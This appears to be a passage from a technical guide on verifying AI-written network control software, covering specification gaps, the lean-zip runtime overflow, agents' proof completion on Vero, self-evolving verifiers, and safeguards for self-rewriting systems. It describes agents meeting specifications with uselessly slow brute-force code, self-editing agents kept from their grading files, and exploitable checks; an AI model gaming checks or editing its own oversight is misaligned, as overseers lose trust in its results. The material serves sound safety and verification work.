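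Preconditions are assumptions too. If a verifier also checks the code that calls `Route`, it will make sure that `s` and `t` differ. Otherwise, the program should check at run time that they differ.

Preconditions can also contradict one another. If one clause required `net` to have at least one link and another required it to have none, no input would qualify, and any function body would pass. To detect such vacuous proofs, DafnyCert adds a claim that is always false and runs the verifier again. If the verifier proves the claim, the assumptions are contradictory, but they may be contradictory even if it fails, because the solver can miss a proof. Finding one real topology for which all the preconditions evaluate to true shows that they don't contradict one another.

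The file does not state the most important assumption about `Route`, which is that `net` matches the real network. If `net` lists a failed link as working, the function can return a path that meets the specification but loses every packet. Incorrect inputs like this caused many of the SDN outages discussed earlier.

### A memory error beneath a verified program

The tools that check and run a proved program can have bugs, as the in-kernel proof checker did. In August, Openwall (2026) published a notice about a flaw in Lean's trusted core, which has since been fixed. The flaw let malicious code running during a build get a proof of a false statement accepted. A recipient should use a version with the fix and build untrusted projects only on an isolated machine.

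Another 2026 case involved the software that runs compiled Lean programs. AI agents had written lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under one gigabyte, compressing then decompressing it returns the original.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know about the proofs, and had Claude attack the rest. Claude mainly used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Almost 106 million runs produced these results:

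| Part | What the proofs covered | What Claude found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | The coding steps and the return of the original data | No memory errors |
| Archive parser, which reads ZIP headers | Nothing | A 156-byte file crashes the program by claiming to hold several exabytes |
| Lean's runtime, written in C++ | Nothing; the proofs assume that it works | A write past the end of a buffer |

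The runtime error came from an addition that overflowed. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. When *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then had the system read up to *n* bytes into them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records a fix on 14 April 2026, after which the program reports an out-of-memory error instead.

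The theorem is still true, because it covers only the mathematical functions for compression and decompression, not memory use, the archive parser or the runtime's C++ code. It would also hold if both functions copied the data unchanged, so the project's other proofs about the compression format matter too. A verified routing program built with the affected version of Lean would have had the same weakness if it used untrusted data to set the size of a read.

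### What agents prove on whole repositories

An agent may also deliver code with some of the proofs missing. In the Vero results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both the code and the proofs. But a repository has 63 specifications on average, and GPT-5.5 proved all of them in only 27 of the 43 repositories. When it was given the code and wrote only the proofs, it completed 25. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 repositories when it wrote both and 10 when it wrote only the proofs. For ten repositories, no agent completed all the proofs within the 90-minute limit, although newer models would probably do better.

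Agents failed most often, 47.1% of the time, on requirements that something exists or that the output accounts for all relevant inputs. One example is the requirement that `Route` return a path whenever one exists. A recipient should therefore check which proofs are missing, because even a high percentage of completed proofs can leave out the one that rules out useless code.

Code may satisfy a complete set of proofs and still be too slow to use. One Vero task is to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference code uses an efficient but complicated algorithm, and the agents could prove only 12 of the 19 specifications for it. Three of the four agents instead wrote programs that try every possible assignment, and proved all 19. These programs give correct answers, but their running time grows exponentially.

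`Route` could meet its specification in the same way, by listing every loop-free path and picking one. A network of 20 routers with a link between every pair has about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ such paths from one router to another, and listing them at a billion per second would take more than six months. The operator has to add a time limit to the specification or measure the speed separately.

### Whether reading the specification is less work

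People often respond to these problems by arguing that reading a specification still takes far less work than reading the code. This is true of `Route`, whose requirements and supporting definitions fit on half a page, while a production routing program may have thousands of lines. The advantage grows if agents often rewrite the program but the requirements stay the same, because people have to review the specification only once.

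Reading the specification instead of the code may not save any reading when the requirements describe the detailed behaviour of one project. In the benchmarks used by Ma and colleagues, the median specification has 16 lines for textbook-style Dafny programs but 117 for models of changes to real Python projects. In one set of 257 of those models, a file without its proof annotations averages 158 lines, of which 122 are specification, so a reviewer would have less to read by checking the code instead.

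A short specification can also be hard to judge. The original requirement for `Route` was a single line that was correct but incomplete. While preparing Vero, Ye and colleagues had agents try to prove that specifications were impossible to meet or that the reference code violated them. This exposed 38 faulty specifications, including some that people had already reviewed.

In one pair of specifications, the first required a function to accept the character "=" as padding, and the second required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Each looks reasonable on its own. The curators' first repair of another group of specifications was also wrong, and a second agent caught the mistake. Reviewers should therefore not only read a specification but also test it with broken variants and wrong outputs and search for contradictions, especially when it is long or written by several people.

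## When the system rewrites its own code or its own verifier

In the cases so far, the code stayed the same after it was checked, but some AI systems replace their control code while the network is running. Dwivedula and colleagues, for example, suggest that a monitor could start a new PolicySmith search when conditions change, while the old program keeps running. Other systems write the specification, the tests or even the verifier used to judge the code.

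A proof covers only one version of a program, so every rewrite needs a new proof, and the check has to finish while the new version is still useful. If a check takes ten minutes and conditions change every hour, the old version runs for an extra ten minutes after each change. But if conditions change every five minutes, each new version is out of date before its check finishes.

A system that writes its own code, tests and specification can also repeat one misunderstanding in all three. Suppose a network carries both IPv4 and IPv6, the older and newer internet protocols, and an AI system has to block guests from the payment servers. If it considers only IPv4, its rules, tests and specification will all cover only IPv4. Every check will pass, but guests will still be able to reach the servers over IPv6.

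If one person writes the code and another writes the specification, and each independently misreads one requirement in 20, both are wrong on one requirement in 400. If one model writes both, misreads requirements at the same rate, and repeats its misreadings, both are wrong on one in 20. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Another remedy is to compare the model's work with something it didn't write, such as real router software.

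### Agents that extend a network verifier

Researchers at ETH Zürich used this remedy in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, published in August 2026. They started with a verifier of about 3,000 lines that turns BGP and a simple form of shortest-path routing into formulas for an SMT solver. AI agents then taught it features it didn't support. The system has three parts:

- A coding agent, either Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, edits the formulas.
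- An oracle, which the researchers trust to be right, takes a configuration and one environment and returns the routes on which the network settles.
- A test generator, always Opus 4.8, reads the coding agent's work and the existing tests, and proposes new tests that might expose an error.

After each edit, the system reruns all the tests, so a fix for one feature can't break another unnoticed. The loop ends when every test passes and the test generator produces no new tests.

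The oracle gives one result for one environment, while the formulas describe all environments at once. Comparing them takes two queries to the solver. In the triangle of routers described earlier, A's best route to the payment servers has a metric of 2 when all links work, and B's has a metric of 1:

```
Query 1:  formulas, all links up, a = 2 and b = 1     should be sat
Query 2:  formulas, all links up, a != 2 or b != 1    should be unsat
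```

Query 1 checks whether the formulas allow the real result, and query 2 checks whether they allow any other. If the formulas left out the link between A and B, A's metric would be 5 and query 1 would fail. If they allowed A to use either of its two routes, query 1 would succeed, because 2 is a possible value, but query 2 would show that 5 is possible too.

Excluding a real state can hide a fault, and including an impossible one can cause a false alarm. The method assumes that the network always settles on the same routes in a given environment, and the researchers considered only such networks.

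| Feature added | Oracle | Tests at the start | Tests at the end (Opus, Sonnet) | Cost (Opus, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas, which divide a large network into regions | Batfish | 316 | 544, 648 | $42, $36 |
| BGP route reflection | Batfish | 484 | 600, 600 | $30, $19 |
| Private networks for separate customers (L3VPN over EVPN) | Emulated FRR routers | 508 | 596, 582 | $37, $25 |

In all six runs, the final formulas agreed with the oracle on every test. A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, did not reach agreement on any of the three features.

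The added tests exposed errors that the original tests had missed. For route reflection, the agents first followed the published standard, but Batfish imitates FRR, which makes two of the standard's comparisons in the opposite order. A test can reveal this difference only if the routes tie on all earlier criteria. The agents corrected the order after the test generator produced such cases.

Formulas that pass the same tests can differ greatly in speed. The researchers used each version to prove that a network stays connected after any single link failure. For OSPF areas with 18 routers, Opus's version produced no answer within 20 minutes, while Sonnet's took 0.16 seconds. Opus's formulas included many impossible paths between areas, whereas Sonnet's included only paths through the border routers. For private networks with 17 routers, Opus's version was faster, taking 0.9 seconds compared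 with 143 for Sonnet's.

The researchers then told the Opus agent that its OSPF formulas also had to work on larger networks, and gave it a measure of the formulas' size. After two more rounds, the agent found the same restriction to border routers. The query took 0.4 seconds, and all 544 tests still passed.

### Why 544 passing tests are not a proof

Each test covers one configuration in one environment. The 40-link network in the earlier example has 821 states with at most two failed links, so 544 tests wouldn't cover even those. The statistical rule for passing tests doesn't apply either, because the test generator selects specific tests instead of drawing them at random.

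Errors can remain after the test generator stops finding new cases to test. In half of the runs, the same model wrote both the formulas and the new tests, so it could have missed the same case in both. The oracle can also be wrong. For OSPF areas, the 544 tests compare the new formulas with Batfish, a hand-written model, so if Batfish misrepresents a router, the new verifier reproduces the mistake.

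The paper points out that hand-written verifiers don't come with proofs either. People test both kinds in similar ways, so an evolved verifier isn't necessarily less reliable, and it takes far less work to extend. To find gaps in the tests, the paper suggests changing parts of the formulas. If a change doesn't affect the result of any test, the tests don't check that part.

### Accepting a rewrite only with a proof

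A stricter approach is to require a proof for every rewrite. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical system that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and a utility function, which counts rewards and the cost of computation. The system searches for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement:

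*Making this rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.*

The option of keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber concedes that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such proofs depend on assumed probabilities for how the environment behaves, so their conclusions about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is a strong objection to proofs about expected utility. It doesn't apply to CCAC's congestion control proofs, which use no probabilities, though they still assume a limit on delays.

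In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no automatic check can accept every improvement and reject everything else, if programs may run for any length of time. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and any program that outputs 1 is better. A candidate can run the check on itself and do the opposite of what the check predicts:

```
if check(current_program, this_program) == ACCEPT: output 0
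else:                                              output 1
```

This candidate is no better if the check accepts it and an improvement if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. A check that makes random choices has the same problem unless it is allowed to be wrong often.

A time limit blocks this trick. The check has to run each candidate up to the limit, so a candidate that runs the whole check inside itself will exceed the limit and score nothing. But the check then measures only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues give a construction in which every accepted update makes the system worse. With ten tasks, it works like this:

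| | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 0 | 10 |
| After one update | 1 | 9 |
| After five updates | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and stops solving another. Retesting with a longer limit from time to time would reveal the loss.

These results matter less for router configurations than for general programs, because in a finite network model a solver can in principle decide whether any configuration meets a requirement. For general programs, a check that requires a proof never accepts a bad rewrite if its logic is sound, but it fails to accept infinitely many good ones.

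### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

A further problem arises when a system approves a successor that will make its own decisions. Suppose version 1 of a controller installs a configuration only after proving in a logic S that the configuration is safe. Version 2 is faster but follows the same rule. Before handing over, version 1 has to prove that everything version 2 installs will be safe:

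1. Version 2 installs a configuration only if S proves that it is safe.
2. If S proves that a configuration is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every configuration that version 2 installs is safe.

Version 1 can prove line 1 by examining version 2's code, but it can't prove line 2 in general. According to Löb's theorem, a consistent logic that includes arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. Here A is the claim that a configuration is safe, and version 1 would need to prove the if-then statement for every configuration, including unsafe ones, for which A is false.

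Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with recognising the difficulty this creates for machines that may act only on proofs. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them too (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). There are several ways around the difficulty.

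Version 2 can submit a proof with each configuration to a checker that neither version can change, so nobody has to trust version 2. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that may replace itself if the update comes with a safety proof and leaves the proof checker unchanged. People have to establish only once that the checker accepts nothing false. Weaver notes that a proof may be too long to check line by line, but this isn't a serious obstacle for the kernel proofs described earlier, which took at most about three seconds to check.

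If updates may change the checker too, the old system has to assume more than the new one to prove it trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar built this into the proof assistant HOL4. Their assumptions concern infinite sets so large that ordinary set theory can't prove they exist. To approve a new system that assumes *n* such sets, nested one inside another, the old system assumes *n* + 1.

**A new checker can be required to accept only what the old one could prove.** *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a working system that replaces its own proof checker ten times as it starts up. Each checker proves that anything its successor accepts also has a proof under the old rules. This statement concerns provability rather than truth, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. Davis and Myreen separately proved in HOL4 that the original 1,700-line program never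 accepts a false statement, and extended the proof to the machine code that runs it.

Milawa's later checkers accept larger steps and therefore shorter proofs, but they can't prove anything that the earlier ones couldn't. Requiring the same of a rewritten network verifier would work if the agent only makes it faster, but not if the agent adds support for OSPF areas, which the old verifier can't reason about.

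One approach is to **weaken what the system claims**. Weaver replaces truth with "assertibility", which means having a perfect justification. Weaver's logic can prove that all its theorems are assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, the logic never proves that a false arithmetic statement is assertible. A machine could use this logic if its designers let it act on statements that are assertible but that it hasn't proved directly.

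**Using probabilities instead of proofs.** *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. It proves that such an agent has no reason to modify itself if the outcome depends only on its behaviour and its separate decisions never work against each other. The paper calls one version of this result unsatisfying because it depends mostly on the second assumption. The result also does not address whether the agent's code is correct.

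For network control, a fixed checker is usually the best of these answers. Controllers may need frequent rewrites as traffic changes, but the checker doesn't, because the rules of logic it applies stay the same.

### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proof requirement and used test scores instead. Their coding agent edits its own Python code, while the language model behind it stays the same. Every new version that can still edit code goes into an archive, from which the system picks the next one to modify, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants.

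Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of real software issues the agent could fix rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run on a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent learned, for instance, to replace part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The agent developed on the first benchmark also scored 28.9% on the second, so its gains weren't limited to the tests it was developed on.

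Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than the versions they came from. Keeping lower-scoring versions helps a search that runs offline, but a system that searched this way on a live network would sometimes make the network worse. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent with a higher score will be better at improving itself, but *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that this isn't always true.

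Later agents rewrite themselves during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it fixes a software issue. This leaves little time to test each version.

Small error rates add up when a system rewrites itself often. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes each check by how often it accepts harmful changes and beneficial ones. Suppose tests let through one harmful rewrite in 1,000, and the system proposes ten harmful rewrites a day. The chance that at least one gets through within 100 days is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A sound verifier accepts no rewrite that violates the property it checks, however many the system proposes.

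### Four practical safeguards

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every version | Each version meets its specification in the model | A delay before every change, and the loss of good versions that the verifier can't prove |
| Prove a fixed interface once | One property holds whatever the code behind the interface does | The interface can enforce only some properties, and it limits what the code can do |
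| Allow only a safe language | Every program uses memory safely and terminates | Some useful programs don't fit, and nothing is known about how well a program works |
| Keep a proved fallback | The system stays within a set limit | Some capacity has to stay in reserve, and the measurements must be reliable |

Verifying every version gives the broadest guarantee. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof, so that properties of the whole system survive the change. The requirements also have to survive each change. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system whose developers set the acceptance tests for each new ability in advance and check that the original safety rules still hold unmodified.

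A fixed interface works well for the payment servers. With the access list on router C, an AI system can rewrite the routing repeatedly without a new proof that guests are blocked, as long as it can't change C's list or create a path around C.

Software can enforce such a restriction. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-editing agent that runs in an isolated environment without access to the code that grades it. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte, and it can restore any earlier version. These protections don't ensure that the checks themselves are correct, and two that the operator had written were exploitable for a full round before someone fixed them.

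Languages such as Vulcan's Anvil rule out crashes but not bad decisions, so they work best in combination with one of the other safeguards.

### Timing a fallback

A fallback lets new code run before anyone has verified it. A monitor switches to a verified controller when the system gets too close to a limit. The switch has to happen early enough to allow for every delay.

Suppose an AI system keeps rewriting the rule a group of servers uses to decide how fast to send over a shared link. The link's queue holds 10 MB and must never overflow. The link forwards 10 Gbit/s, and the servers together can send at most 12 Gbit/s. The queue can therefore grow by at most 2 Gbit/s, or 0.25 MB per millisecond.

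| Delay | Longest time | Growth of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the monitor's next reading | 5 ms | 1.25 MB |
| Order to switch reaches the servers | 6 ms | 1.5 MB |
| Servers start the fallback | 3 ms | 0.75 MB |
| Packets already on their way arrive | 6 ms | 1.5 MB |
| Total | 20 ms | 5 MB |

The monitor has to trigger the switch to the fallback when the queue reaches 10 − 5 = 5 MB. If the fallback sends 8 Gbit/s in total, the queue shrinks by 0.25 MB per millisecond, so even a full queue empties in 40 milliseconds.

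This calculation assumes that the order arrives. If the network may lose it once and the monitor repeats it after 10 milliseconds, the queue can grow by another 2.5 MB, so the monitor has to send the first order when the queue reaches 2.5 MB. If the network may lose it twice, the threshold falls to zero and the new rule can never run.

A safer design lets the servers use the new rule only while they have permission. After every reading below the threshold, the monitor sends a permission that expires 12 milliseconds after the reading. If the queue crosses the threshold just after a reading, the last permission expires within 12 milliseconds, however many messages the network loses. Starting the fallback and waiting for packets already in transit takes another 9 milliseconds. The queue grows by at most 5.25 MB in these 21 milliseconds, so a threshold of 4.75 MB is low enough. The servers' clocks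 have to agree with the monitor's, and a lost permission can trigger the fallback unnecessarily.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to return to the new code. If it returned as soon as the queue fell below 4.75 MB, faulty code could refill the queue immediately, and the servers would keep switching back and forth. The monitor could instead wait until the queue falls to 1 MB, and reject a version that has triggered the fallback several times.

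The fallback guarantees only that the queue doesn't overflow. A rule that sends almost nothing never fills the queue, so the fallback would never replace it. To prevent this, the monitor also has to measure how much of the link the servers use when they have data to send.

A system can violate some requirements without warning. A queue fills gradually, but the first guest packet that reaches a payment server is already a violation, and switching to another controller afterwards can't undo it. For such requirements, the operator needs either a fixed barrier, such as the access list on C, or a proof for each version before it runs.
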